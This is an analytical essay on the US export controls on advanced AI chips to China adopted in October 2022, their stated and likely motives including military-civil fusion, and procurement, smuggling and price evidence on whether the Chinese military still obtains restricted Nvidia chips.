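A designer could bring the density under 5.92 by spreading the same circuits over slightly more silicon. To discourage this, BIS created a lower tier of controlled chips that included those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92, as the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. To get below 3.2, each of the three chips would need more than 520 square millimeters of silicon, nearly twice as much as before, which would make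 it considerably more expensive to produce.

Cutting the A100 into four would work better. Each piece would have a TPP of 1,248, below the minimum of 1,600, so the rule would not cover it, whatever its density. But the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips, and moving data among them would reduce speed and use more energy.

For some chips just below the main threshold, BIS let sellers notify it before shipping instead of applying for an ordinary license, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023). It also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centers. This spared most gaming hardware, but a limit based on computing power will sometimes cover a product that almost nobody buys for military work. Nvidia's filing lists the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, among the products that the revision affected.

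The revision kept the license requirement for all of China. It also extended the chip controls to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they took delivery.

### The reasons BIS gave

In the explanation that opens the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave three reasons for its controls on chips and supercomputers. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as jamming and radar. It also said China was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI to monitor its own citizens without regard for human rights.

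These claims are about what China does with the technology. BIS could believe all of them and still think it possible to tell military buyers from civilian ones. Its most specific example involves a clearly military buyer, the National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in its Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers. BIS believed these supercomputers were supporting nuclear weapons work.

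The example shows that American chips helped a military program, and is a good reason to worry about supercomputers. But it is weak support for restricting every buyer in China, because the obvious response to a known military university is to stop selling to it.

The surveillance argument is a somewhat better justification for a country-wide limit. A company that builds camera networks for city governments may have no connection to the PLA, so even a complete list of military buyers could omit it. But BIS could also have listed surveillance companies, and had already listed several, including SenseTime and Megvii.

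Military-civil fusion first appears in a background paragraph introducing the whole rule. BIS wrote that China had "mobilized vast resources to support its defense modernization", and named the fusion strategy as part of that effort. This makes fusion one reason to regard China's military progress as a threat. BIS did not say there that fusion had made buyers hard to identify.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited military-civil fusion when it explained new limits on Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. American law already barred US citizens, residents and companies from supporting certain weapons programs abroad, but generally only if they knew they were doing so. BIS wrote that fusion "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses", and that this weakened the existing controls.

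The "items" in that sentence include chips that China makes. An American engineer who services a machine in a Shanghai chip factory may not know whether the factory's chips will go into phones or missiles. BIS therefore required Americans to get a license before supporting factories that make sufficiently advanced chips, even when they can't determine how the chips will be used. Processors counted as sufficiently advanced if they were made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometers or less, or had non-planar transistors.

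Kannan and Rizvi quote the sentence while introducing the logic of the whole rule, so a reader of their guide could easily conclude that BIS gave it as the reason for the chip threshold. In the rule itself, BIS uses the sentence to explain why knowledge was a poor test for Americans working with Chinese chip factories.

The same reasoning could apply to chip sales. If an engineer can't tell whether a factory serves the military, a distributor will often be unable to tell whether a university does. BIS had made much the same point about buyers in its two rules of April 2020, and the August letters cited the risk of diversion to military users. Officials probably still had this problem in mind in October.

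But the rule's text doesn't establish how much weight officials gave military-civil fusion. An agency doesn't have to list every motive in a rule, and military uses alone were enough to satisfy the law, so the lack of a sentence linking the chip threshold to fusion is only weak evidence that fusion didn't matter. It is still a reason not to call the threshold BIS's declared answer to fusion. BIS said it wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing for harmful uses, and it never explained in the rule why more careful screening couldn't do that.

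The Chinese government rejected the stated reasons. In December 2022 it filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization, and its commerce ministry accused the United States of having "overstretched the notion of national security".

### What CSET had recommended

The rule followed only part of the advice CSET had published four months earlier. CSET had recommended controlling chips by their technical features, doing so jointly with Taiwan and South Korea, and avoiding an embargo.

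BIS adopted the technical features. It left mid-range chips alone, which preserved much of the trade that CSET wanted to protect. For chips above the threshold, though, the presumption of denial was close to an embargo. Case-by-case license review would have kept the same threshold and let officials approve sales to a hospital or a weather service.

BIS also acted before its partners did. It described the new control as unilateral and promised to replace it with a multilateral one if other governments agreed to control the same technology. It relied on the foreign direct product rule, which bound Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers whether or not their governments had adopted similar controls. This was much faster than negotiating, and it worked because those manufacturers needed American technology. But it also gave the manufacturers and their governments a reason to resent the rule,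 which was part of CSET's objection to an embargo.

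## Was military-civil fusion the real reason for the change?

There are three main explanations for the October 2022 rule. One is that military-civil fusion left American officials no workable way to block only the PLA. Another is that the Biden administration wanted the largest possible technological lead over China, whoever the Chinese buyers were. The Chinese government's explanation is that the United States wanted to hold back a commercial rival and used national security as an excuse. All three could be partly true, since officials could have supported the rule for different reasons.

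### Fusion and the failure of narrower rules

Days after BIS announced the rule, Gregory Allen, who had worked on AI strategy at the Defense Department, gave a well-known version of the fusion explanation in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Allen wrote that fusion aims to make China's best commercial AI available to its military, so the United States couldn't restrict the military without also affecting commercial companies. In Allen's view, the administration had given up trying to separate the two for the most powerful chips.

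The main evidence is the case of the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS listed in 2015. American companies then stopped selling to it directly. But according to Allen, the university used shell companies to get Intel's newest Xeon processors and kept building world-class supercomputers with them.

The Xeon example is good evidence that a list of barred buyers doesn't keep chips from all of them, but it is much weaker evidence about fusion, because the university belongs to the military and was easy to identify. Fusion may make Chinese companies more willing to resell to the PLA, but the example doesn't show how much more willing.

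Allen also summarized the administration's reasoning as a message to Beijing that if its policy is fusion, the only realistic way to prevent military use is to end all sales. The message appears in quotation marks, but the wording is Allen's and not an official statement. Fusion was not the only reason Allen gave for the rule. The same article lists espionage, forced technology transfer and the repression in Xinjiang among the provocations that led to it, and describes the policy as an attempt to strangle large parts of China's technology industry.

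### A larger lead

On September 16, 2022, three weeks after the letters to Nvidia and AMD and three weeks before the general rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a new goal for export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

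The difference between these goals grows over time. Suppose a new generation of AI chips arrives every two years with twice the power of the last. If the United States always lets China buy chips two generations old, those chips will always have a quarter of the power of the best ones. If it instead fixes the limit at today's best chip, the chips China can buy will have half the power of the best after two years, a quarter after four and an eighth after six. Allen reported in a CSIS analysis that the administration intended to hold its limits constant while the rest of the world moved ahead.

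Sullivan did not mention military-civil fusion. The word "fusion" appears once in the prepared text, in a passage about clean energy. The speech covered technology policy in general, so the omission is weak evidence. But the goal Sullivan set doesn't depend on military-civil fusion, because a chip sold to a purely civilian Chinese AI company also narrows the American lead.

Rasser and Wolf (2022), who supported the rule, argued in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers was itself a security risk, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". On this view, even a perfect list of military buyers would not have removed the risk. Wolf had run export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017.

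The lead still had a military purpose. Sullivan said advances in computing were driving military modernization, and called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers". People who wanted to preserve the lead could also disagree about how. A commentary from CNAS (2023) argued that the United States should keep China dependent on American chips and cut it off only when necessary, since the power to do so was becoming more valuable. Rasser and Wolf doubted that this power would last, partly because researchers were looking for ways to train AI with less computing.

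### Economic containment

The Chinese government objected within a day. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing trade measures to maintain "technological hegemony", according to Reuters' *China says U.S. abusing trade measures with chip export controls* (2022). The ministry said Washington wanted to "maliciously block and suppress" Chinese companies, according to AP's *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips* (2022). The commerce ministry called the controls "technological bullying", in an unofficial translation from Export Compliance Daily's *China Criticizes New US Export Controls* (2022). Nearly four years later, the commerce ministry was still accusing Washington of abusing export controls in the name of national security, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

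These statements treat national security in general as the pretext. Critics could easily say the same of fusion in particular, and American officials had made that easier. According to CNAS, they had used fusion to justify banning Huawei from American networks and to argue for separating the American and Chinese economies. The Trump administration also called TikTok an active participant in fusion when it tried to ban the app, but produced little evidence that the app had harmed national security, according to an article in Defense One (2021).

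Some Western commentators also described the rule as containment. The Business Standard's *Biden’s chip limits on China mark a war of high-tech attrition* called it "technological containment, pure and simple". Sheehan (2022) wrote in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" China's chip manufacturing. But calling the rule containment doesn't show the motive behind it, because a government can try to slow a rival's technology either out of fear of the rival's army or to protect its own companies' profits.

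Jon Bateman, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, objected mainly to how broad American restrictions were becoming. In his Carnegie Endowment report *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), published six months before the rule, he warned that without a clear strategy, Washington could do too little to reduce technological interdependence but would more likely do too much. After the rule, he wrote in Foreign Policy that officials had "imposed disproportionate measures" and adopted a "quasi-containment strategy", in passages quoted by Geopolitical Economy, a website critical of US foreign policy. He expected this mindset to lead to a much broader separation of the two countries' technology.

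A reader could accept this criticism and still believe that every American official sincerely feared the PLA. Under the old sliding scale, a lead of two generations was enough. The goal of a lead "as large as possible" sets no limit, so it gives officials no obvious reason to leave the next technology uncontrolled.

### The case against blaming fusion

In a 2021 CNAS paper on the myths and realities of military-civil fusion, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argue that Xi's intense interest in the policy was a sign of weakness. They say Chinese leaders made fusion a national strategy because decades of similar efforts had stalled.

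Private companies that wanted military work faced high barriers. The licenses they needed could cost up to 1 million yuan (about $141,000) and take several years to get. In 2016 only about 1,000 private companies held the certificate for work on advanced weapons, although many other kinds of military work didn't require it. Xi did little to reform the state-owned conglomerates, whose monopolies discouraged private competitors.

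China's biggest internet companies had further reasons to be cautious about military work. Many had foreign investors, which disqualified them from some licenses, and a visible military role could hurt their business overseas. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, left the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty. Kania and Laskai acknowledge some military involvement among the others. Baidu, for example, had a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group that reportedly worked on AI for military command.

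They also point out that American companies do a great deal of defense work. Government, universities and private industry in the United States together produced the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth technology. Amazon and Microsoft competed fiercely for a Pentagon cloud contract. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, but kept looking for other military work. Chinese experts also call the American system military-civil fusion, and think the United States has achieved more of it than any other country.

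The comparison undercuts the idea that commercial companies with military contracts are a problem unique to China. By the same reasoning, China could treat every American technology company as part of the Pentagon. American worries about chips can still be reasonable, since a government can help its own army and have good reason not to help a rival's.

Kania and Laskai also thought American officials were confusing fusion with the theft of foreign technology. A May 2020 order restricting student visas defined fusion as acquiring and diverting foreign technology, although fusion is mostly about China's own industry. Many people who pass technology to the PLA have no obvious connection to fusion programs. Kania and Laskai worried that the confusion would lead officials to cut ties indiscriminately and still miss some of the people passing on technology.

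They suggested that American policy could instead discourage Chinese companies with international ambitions from working for the PLA. An end-user rule does this, at least in principle, because a company that avoids military work can keep buying American chips. A country-wide presumption of denial removes that incentive, since the company loses the chips whether or not it works for the PLA.

But the PLA can get chips even if fusion works poorly. Although weapons licenses and state monopolies make it hard for a private company to develop a missile, they do little to stop a dealer from reselling graphics cards. In a Defense One article, the team behind the CNAS paper acknowledged that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.

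Shared research has a similar effect. Navy and civilian scientists who work in one laboratory can use the same server. Even if 98 percent of private technology companies have nothing to do with defense, the other 2 percent of a large industry can give the PLA many routes to the chips, and the number of routes is what matters for the controls.

Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and eventually surpass the United States. The skeptics are right that officials exaggerated how complete fusion was. That doesn't justify the old end-user rules, but it does mean that much of the case against them rests on resale, which armies can use with or without a fusion policy.

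### Comparing the explanations with the rule

The rule's contents are a better test of officials' motives than the speeches, because officials worried mainly about fusion should have chosen somewhat different restrictions than officials seeking a larger lead or an economic advantage.

| What BIS did | Fits worry about fusion? | Fits desire for a larger lead? | Fits desire for an economic advantage? |
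| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused chips even to plainly civilian buyers | Partly | Mostly | Yes for Chinese buyers, no for American companies in China |
| Restricted chipmaking tools | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Left weaker chips mostly free | Only if the worry was large-scale computing | Yes | Partly |
| Treated foreign-owned chip plants more leniently | Yes | Partly | Yes |

#### Civilian buyers

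BIS applied the presumption of denial even to American companies' own data centers in China, which suggests that telling military and civilian buyers apart was not its only concern. If it had been, BIS could have required a license for every sale and approved the buyers it managed to clear.

Concern about fusion could justify refusing any buyer in China, because the buyer might resell the chips or let the PLA use them. That reasoning makes sense for an order of 5,000 chips, but less so for a hospital that wants eight. The desire for a lead over China doesn't fully explain refusing the hospital either, because eight chips would hardly affect the balance between the two countries. BIS may have found it easier to refuse nearly everyone than to investigate about 1,600 applications a year.

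Refusing American companies' own data centers is difficult to explain as economic policy, since it hurt both the companies and their American suppliers.

#### Chipmaking tools

Buyers of chipmaking machines are much easier to identify than buyers of chips. Allen told The Wire China that it is "reasonably easy" to know which plant a huge machine goes to, though spare parts are harder to track. Military-civil fusion can still be a reason to restrict the machines, because the plant's chips might later go into weapons. BIS gave a similar reason for its limits on Americans who help Chinese chip plants.

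Fusion also gave officials a legal argument for the controls. US law already let them restrict help with developing weapons of mass destruction, and according to Rasser and Wolf, officials reasoned that because of fusion, supporting an advanced Chinese chip plant was essentially the same thing. That is consistent with the Chinese view of fusion as a justification, but officials may also have believed the argument.

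The tool limits alone don't distinguish the explanations well, because anyone who wants to keep powerful chips out of China, for whatever reason, has to stop Chinese factories from making replacements. Allen makes this point in a CSIS analysis about the August letters, which on their own would have led Nvidia's customers to switch to Chinese chip designers.

But besides blocking new factories, BIS cut off equipment and American support for advanced production lines already running, including those of YMTC, a maker of flash memory. Apple had been considering YMTC as a supplier for iPhones sold in China. Flash memory could conceivably have military uses, but the decision fits Sullivan's goal better, since he had specifically named memory chips.

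#### Weaker chips

BIS kept most mid-range chips under the old end-user and end-use rules, even though the PLA could use those chips too. That is odd if officials mainly worried that the PLA could hide among civilian buyers.

Leaving them alone fits the lead explanation well. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* links the 2022 limits to Sullivan's idea of a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on the most advanced chips while American companies go on selling the rest. It fits the fusion explanation only if officials cared mainly about large-scale military computing, such as simulating nuclear weapons. That is quite plausible, because many of the military uses BIS described were of that kind. In that case, military needs determined which chips BIS restricted, and fusion was part of the reason the restriction covered every buyer.

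The unrestricted trade in weaker chips is also some evidence against economic containment as the motive. Allen told The Wire China that the chip limits covered only about one percentage point of the global semiconductor market. China's share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity had risen from 9 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2021, mostly in older technology, and the rule did little to limit that growth. A Chinese official could reply that the United States was happy to keep China as a customer as long as it didn't become a competitor in the most valuable technology.

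#### Foreign-owned plants

The more lenient treatment of foreign-owned chip plants is weak evidence for any of the explanations. It fits the fusion explanation fairly well, because a plant owned by a South Korean company is less likely to be part of Beijing's plans for its defense industry. But South Korea had invested heavily in plants in China, and Allen thought the leniency would help win its cooperation. The United States needed allies whatever its motive for the controls.

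### Would better lists have been enough without fusion?

Suppose that China had no fusion policy, and that in 2022 BIS had extended its military end-user rule to GPUs made anywhere with American technology. Suppose it had also kept a much better list of military buyers and their suppliers. These changes would have closed the gap that let PLA units order American-designed chips from Taiwan under their own names.

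Resale would still have been a problem. Allen wrote that Chinese organizations could change shell companies within days or weeks, and he hoped new procedures would let BIS block a suspicious buyer within 60 days. If replacing a blocked company took 14 days, the PLA would be without a supplier for 14 days out of every 74, or about a fifth of the time. It could avoid that gap by setting up the next company in advance.

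BIS was also poorly equipped to keep a good list. Allen (2023) testified in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* that its analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel, and that their main databases crashed routinely. Allen thought better software could make analysts five to ten times as productive. He recommended another $44.6 million a year, including $25 million for better technology and $18.4 million for enforcement, with 48 more positions. The total is about a ninth of the $400 million in Nvidia sales that the August letters put at risk.

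So the United States had not tried especially hard to make lists work before it adopted a country-wide limit. More money would not have solved everything, because analysts were already finding more suspicious companies than BIS had staff to inspect, and checks in China required Beijing's permission.

Without fusion, better lists and wider jurisdiction would probably have stopped most large military purchases, because an order for thousands of chips is hard to hide. They would not have stopped a laboratory from buying a few dozen through a dealer. Fusion makes large purchases harder to stop too, because a civilian company or university can buy the chips openly for its own use and then do some work for the PLA.

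None of this would have satisfied an administration that wanted as large a lead as possible, because even a perfect list would have let Chinese civilians buy the best chips. The Dutch government, by contrast, was willing in December 2022 to stop exports to military users but had not agreed to broader limits on chipmaking tools for mostly commercial products, according to Rasser and Wolf. It had money at stake, since ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, made nearly 15 percent of its sales in China. Still, its reluctance suggests that a government could know about military-civil fusion without concluding that it had to restrict every buyer.

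### How much fusion explains

Fusion doesn't explain the timing very well. Xi announced it as a national strategy in 2015, and BIS cited it in April 2020 when it tightened the rules about military buyers, but BIS didn't extend those rules to all GPU sales. There is little sign that fusion advanced dramatically in the next two and a half years. During that time, though, Nvidia developed much more powerful chips, CSET published its evidence of the PLA's orders, and Sullivan announced a new goal.

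Fusion is most useful for explaining why BIS required a license for every buyer in China, because it gave officials good reason to doubt that they or the sellers could identify the military buyers. It explains less well why BIS refused nearly all of those licenses or tried to damage chip factories that were already running. The desire for a larger lead over China better explains both decisions.

Military-civil fusion was probably a real but secondary reason for the change. An administration with Sullivan's goal would probably have adopted something close to the October rule even if China had never had a fusion policy. If fusion had been the only concern, the administration would more likely have required licenses for all sales and then approved the buyers it could clear. Economic advantage may have appealed to some officials, but it doesn't fit well as the main motive, because the rule cost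 American companies some of their most valuable sales and left most of the chip trade alone.

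## Has the Chinese military still obtained restricted chips since 2022?

Chinese military units have kept asking for restricted American chips since October 2022, and suppliers have kept agreeing to provide them. Restricted chips have certainly reached China, so some have very probably reached the PLA, but nobody outside China has shown how many. There are also signs that getting the chips is now slower and harder for the PLA. Those signs are better evidence of whether the country-wide limit works than the fact that some chips get through.

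### Requests, awards, deliveries and military use

News stories often say that the PLA "bought" or "acquired" chips when the record behind the story shows only a request or a contract award. A military unit first publishes a request, then awards the contract to a supplier, who may not deliver the chips. If the chips arrive, the unit may use them for weapons research or to run an office system.

In January 2025, the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, announced that it intended to buy a server with eight Nvidia H100s, according to Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*. Such requests show that somebody wanted the chips, but not that anyone was able to supply them.

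A contract award is better evidence, because the supplier has promised to deliver and Chinese law requires public buyers to check that the supplier can. But suppliers sometimes exaggerate. The PLA banned 100 Trust, the IT firm in Shanxi, for submitting falsified documents.

### The PLA's procurement records

The largest collection of records comes from WireScreen, a company that sells intelligence about Chinese businesses. In *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen announced that it had analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a particular AI chip. Military units sought Nvidia chips by name or technical specification in more than 500 cases, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

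Not all of these were attempts to get around the country-wide limit, because the records start three years before it existed. The announcement gives totals for four chips:

| Chip | Records that name it | When the country-wide license requirement began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 177 | 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | 2023 |

The buyers came from nearly every branch of the PLA and included units that simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, was the largest buyer among the branches. Some of the clearest evidence in the records of what a chip was for is a January 2024 request from one of the force's units for four servers with A100s that had to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords.

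WireScreen found 374 companies in the supply network. Some were large, publicly traded IT firms, while others had a single employee and existed only to bid for one buyer's contracts. Some switched abruptly from trading food to distributing GPUs. Military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which made the order look like a domestic purchase. In late 2022, a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a construction contract, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

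The largest contract, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), was for a computing cluster with 474 nodes, or linked servers, at the National University of Defense Technology. The announcement doesn't list the chips the cluster would use, so the contract can't be counted as a purchase of restricted ones. If the university put a restricted chip in every node, the order would be bigger than most others researchers have described.

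WireScreen has a commercial reason to emphasize hidden military suppliers, since its customers pay it to find them. Its announcement says the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, and John Costello, who wrote the report, told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Both claims go further than the records, which include cases in which suppliers agreed to deliver but don't document the final delivery.

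An April 2026 CSET analysis found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, some of it restricted and some not. Many of the requests also require domestic technology. CSET says it can't assess from these documents how many American chips the PLA uses.

Small orders can still matter. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to help model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, using Chinese language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The DeepSeek model had 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can just about hold the model, and sixteen could run several copies at once. The laboratory wasn't trying to train a leading model from scratch, which would take far more chips.

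### What universities have bought

More recent evidence comes from university records of contract awards rather than purchase requests. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, named a supplier for two Nvidia H200s in October 2026, according to the Reuters investigation *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). The price for both was 874,700 yuan, or about $61,500 per chip. The university has been on the Entity List since 2001.

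Although the headline says the university "bought" the chips, EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) points out that the award notice doesn't confirm that they arrived or where they came from. The supplier may have planned to use smuggled chips, or to resell chips that had entered China under the licenses available since January 2026, though a resale to this university would also have broken the rules.

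The chips were for the management school, which makes a weapons program seem less likely. The university's five contracts to rent computing power, all from 2026, are more suggestive. Its cybersecurity school signed two, each to rent servers with eight H200s for seven months, to train and adapt AI models. Another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Engineers need such simulations to design missiles, but also bridges and passenger aircraft.

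Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found other universities and research institutes buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips. Shenzhen University, for example, paid for three H100s in September. Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, bought four A800s in April, according to a copy of the story on another site, *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). The 26 records show that this trade exists but are too few to show how large it is.

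C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutions procured. It says this almost certainly understates the real flow, because it could count only chips that the documents mention. But one of its examples is a Shanghai Maritime University tender that had not yet led to an award, so "procured" slightly overstates what the records show.

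C4ADS also has some of the best evidence of delivery. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs in trade data, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The data don't show whether any of the chips reached the military.

| Evidence | Request | Award | Delivery | Military use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
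| WireScreen | Yes | Yes, in some cases | No | Only as a stated purpose |
| CSET, April 2026 | Yes | No | No | Only as a stated purpose |
| Baptista | Yes | Yes | No | No, though some buyers have military ties |
| C4ADS, university records | Yes | Yes, in most of its examples | No | No, though most buyers have government and defense ties |
| C4ADS, trade data | No | No | Yes, to Hong Kong and mainland China | No |

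None of this evidence traces a restricted chip from a PLA request to a PLA machine room. I would still be very surprised if no such chip had arrived, because the PLA has made hundreds of requests over several years, some of them had willing suppliers, and smugglers sell the same chips in China.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia says the PLA doesn't depend on its products. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly and untrue to suggest the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", because China had enough domestic chips for every military purpose, "with millions to spare". The company also told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested.

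The point about domestic chips is fairly strong. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) argues for tighter limits and thinks Huawei is well behind Nvidia, yet he reports that Huawei will make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. The PLA could take 7,500 of them and use only 1 percent of the supply. Reuters has found that PLA-affiliated organizations were seeking and using Huawei chips.

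But if domestic chips were as good for every purpose, PLA units would have had little reason to keep naming Nvidia's through 2025. They may have software written for Nvidia chips, or they may find those chips faster. Nvidia denies that the Chinese military relies on its products, but an army can want and benefit from a product without relying on it.

The comparison with 100,000-chip systems is much weaker. Companies need that many chips to train and serve the most advanced models, but a military unit can crack passwords or run a finished model on a few servers.

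"A few dozen" is also a guess, because the public records don't show deliveries. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, according to The Wire China. If 1 percent of them went to the military, a share I made up, that would be 1,400 chips, which is tiny by the AI industry's standards but plenty for many laboratories.

Nvidia had long denied that anyone was smuggling its most advanced chips into China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly acknowledged smuggling for the first time, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over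 AI and national security*.

Huang also described how little a chipmaker may know about its customers. He said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

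The testimony was about smuggling into China and doesn't establish that the PLA received anything. But it makes Nvidia's other assurances harder to accept without evidence. Huang had also once been certain that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons. According to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*, he no longer expressed that certainty when House members questioned him two days before the Senate hearing.

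### Models trained on American chips

The PLA can also benefit from American chips without obtaining them, by adopting language models that Chinese companies trained on them. CSET found PLA requests for systems based on DeepSeek's models, including one for translation and flight path analysis and another for controlling a group of unmanned vehicles. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months of 2025. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, and research by Epoch AI, cited by The Wire China, found that developers had used Western hardware for more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024. No rule about who buys a chip can stop this, because the buyer may be a wholly civilian company and the PLA receives only software. A country-wide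 limit can't stop it completely either, because existing models can still run on Chinese chips. But by leaving Chinese AI companies with fewer chips, it can slow the development of new models that the PLA could adopt.

### Did the country-wide limit reduce access?

Some chips got through, but this is weak evidence against the country-wide limit, because some would get through under nearly any rule. If PLA units tried 500 times to get restricted chips and the limit stopped 95 percent of the attempts, 25 would still succeed. A journalist who found five of those could write much the same story as if the limit had stopped none.

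Counting records doesn't show how well a rule works, because the number of successful tenders can rise even as the chance of success falls. Suppose that before a rule the PLA published 50 tenders a year and 90 percent succeeded, for a total of 45. After the rule, it publishes 150 a year because it has become more interested in AI, and 40 percent succeed, for a total of 60, even though the rule has cut the chance of success by more than half. Failed tenders can also inflate the count of requests, because a unit that tries again publishes another notice.

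Price, delay and the share of tenders that fail are more informative because they would change if the rule made chips harder to get and would otherwise stay much the same.

#### Delays and failed tenders

WireScreen reports failed tenders and shortages of suppliers after the controls. For example, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a leading research institute of the Cyberspace Force, seems to have had more trouble getting chips after the 2022 and 2023 controls, although BIS had put it on the Entity List in 2019. According to The New York Times, some of its tenders for American AI technology failed, and it had to advertise them again in another form. Since the institute was already listed, this suggests that the newer rules limited its access more than the listing alone had.

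Costello estimates that the PLA took about a year to adapt. It lowered some technical requirements and brought in new kinds of companies to buy the chips. A year's delay helps the United States, but much less than keeping the chips away permanently would.

The announcement doesn't give the share of tenders that failed before and after October 2022, which would be the best single figure for judging the change. Even that figure would need careful interpretation, since tenders also fail when the budget is too low or too few companies bid.

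#### The A800 as a rough test

For about a year, until October 2023, the country-wide limit covered the A100, while only the end-user and end-use rules applied to the similar A800.

According to WireScreen, the A800 has 70 records from its roughly twelve months of legal sale. The A100 has 177, but Nvidia introduced it in 2020, so it averages about 32 a year through 2025. PLA units and related buyers therefore seem to have asked for the A800 at about twice the yearly rate of the A100. This is consistent with their turning to the chip that civilian dealers could legally stock.

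The comparison is crude because interest in AI was rising quickly in 2023, which would have increased requests for any new chip, and because the yearly average hides what happened to A100 requests that year. The records also count requests rather than deliveries. Still, this is one of the few cases in which the PLA faced both kinds of rule at once, and it favors the country-wide limit.

#### Prices

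A country-wide limit should raise the price a barred laboratory pays for chips, because that price must cover smuggling as well as the dealer's risk in selling to the laboratory.

The price of smuggled chips in 2026 suggests that this cost can be large. In November, sellers in China were offering servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. By June, five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, according to James (2026) in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

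However, the premium seems to be recent. The Taiwanese site TechNews reports in *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) that, according to Chinese dealers who spoke to the Financial Times, the price of a B300 server more than doubled in the six months to June 2026, from about 4 million yuan (roughly $560,000). That earlier price is close to the American price implied by Ferreira's figures. The servers may not have been identical, but it looks as if a buyer in late 2025 could get a banned server for little more than an American company would pay.

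The country-wide limit had been in force for three years without making these servers much more expensive, and the price jumped around the time of a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. American enforcement doesn't explain the whole increase, because demand was also growing and Beijing was blocking H200 imports for its own reasons. But if smugglers can evade a license requirement cheaply, it may not raise the PLA's costs much more than an end-user rule would.

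High prices also affect the PLA less than they affect companies. A weapons laboratory that needs sixteen chips can probably pay five times the usual price, while a firm that needs 10,000 may not be able to.

#### The right comparison

The country-wide limit almost certainly reduced the PLA's access compared with the rules it replaced. In 2020 military units could order American-designed GPUs through ordinary dealers. Since 2022 they have had to use shell companies, accept weaker hardware and repeat failed tenders.

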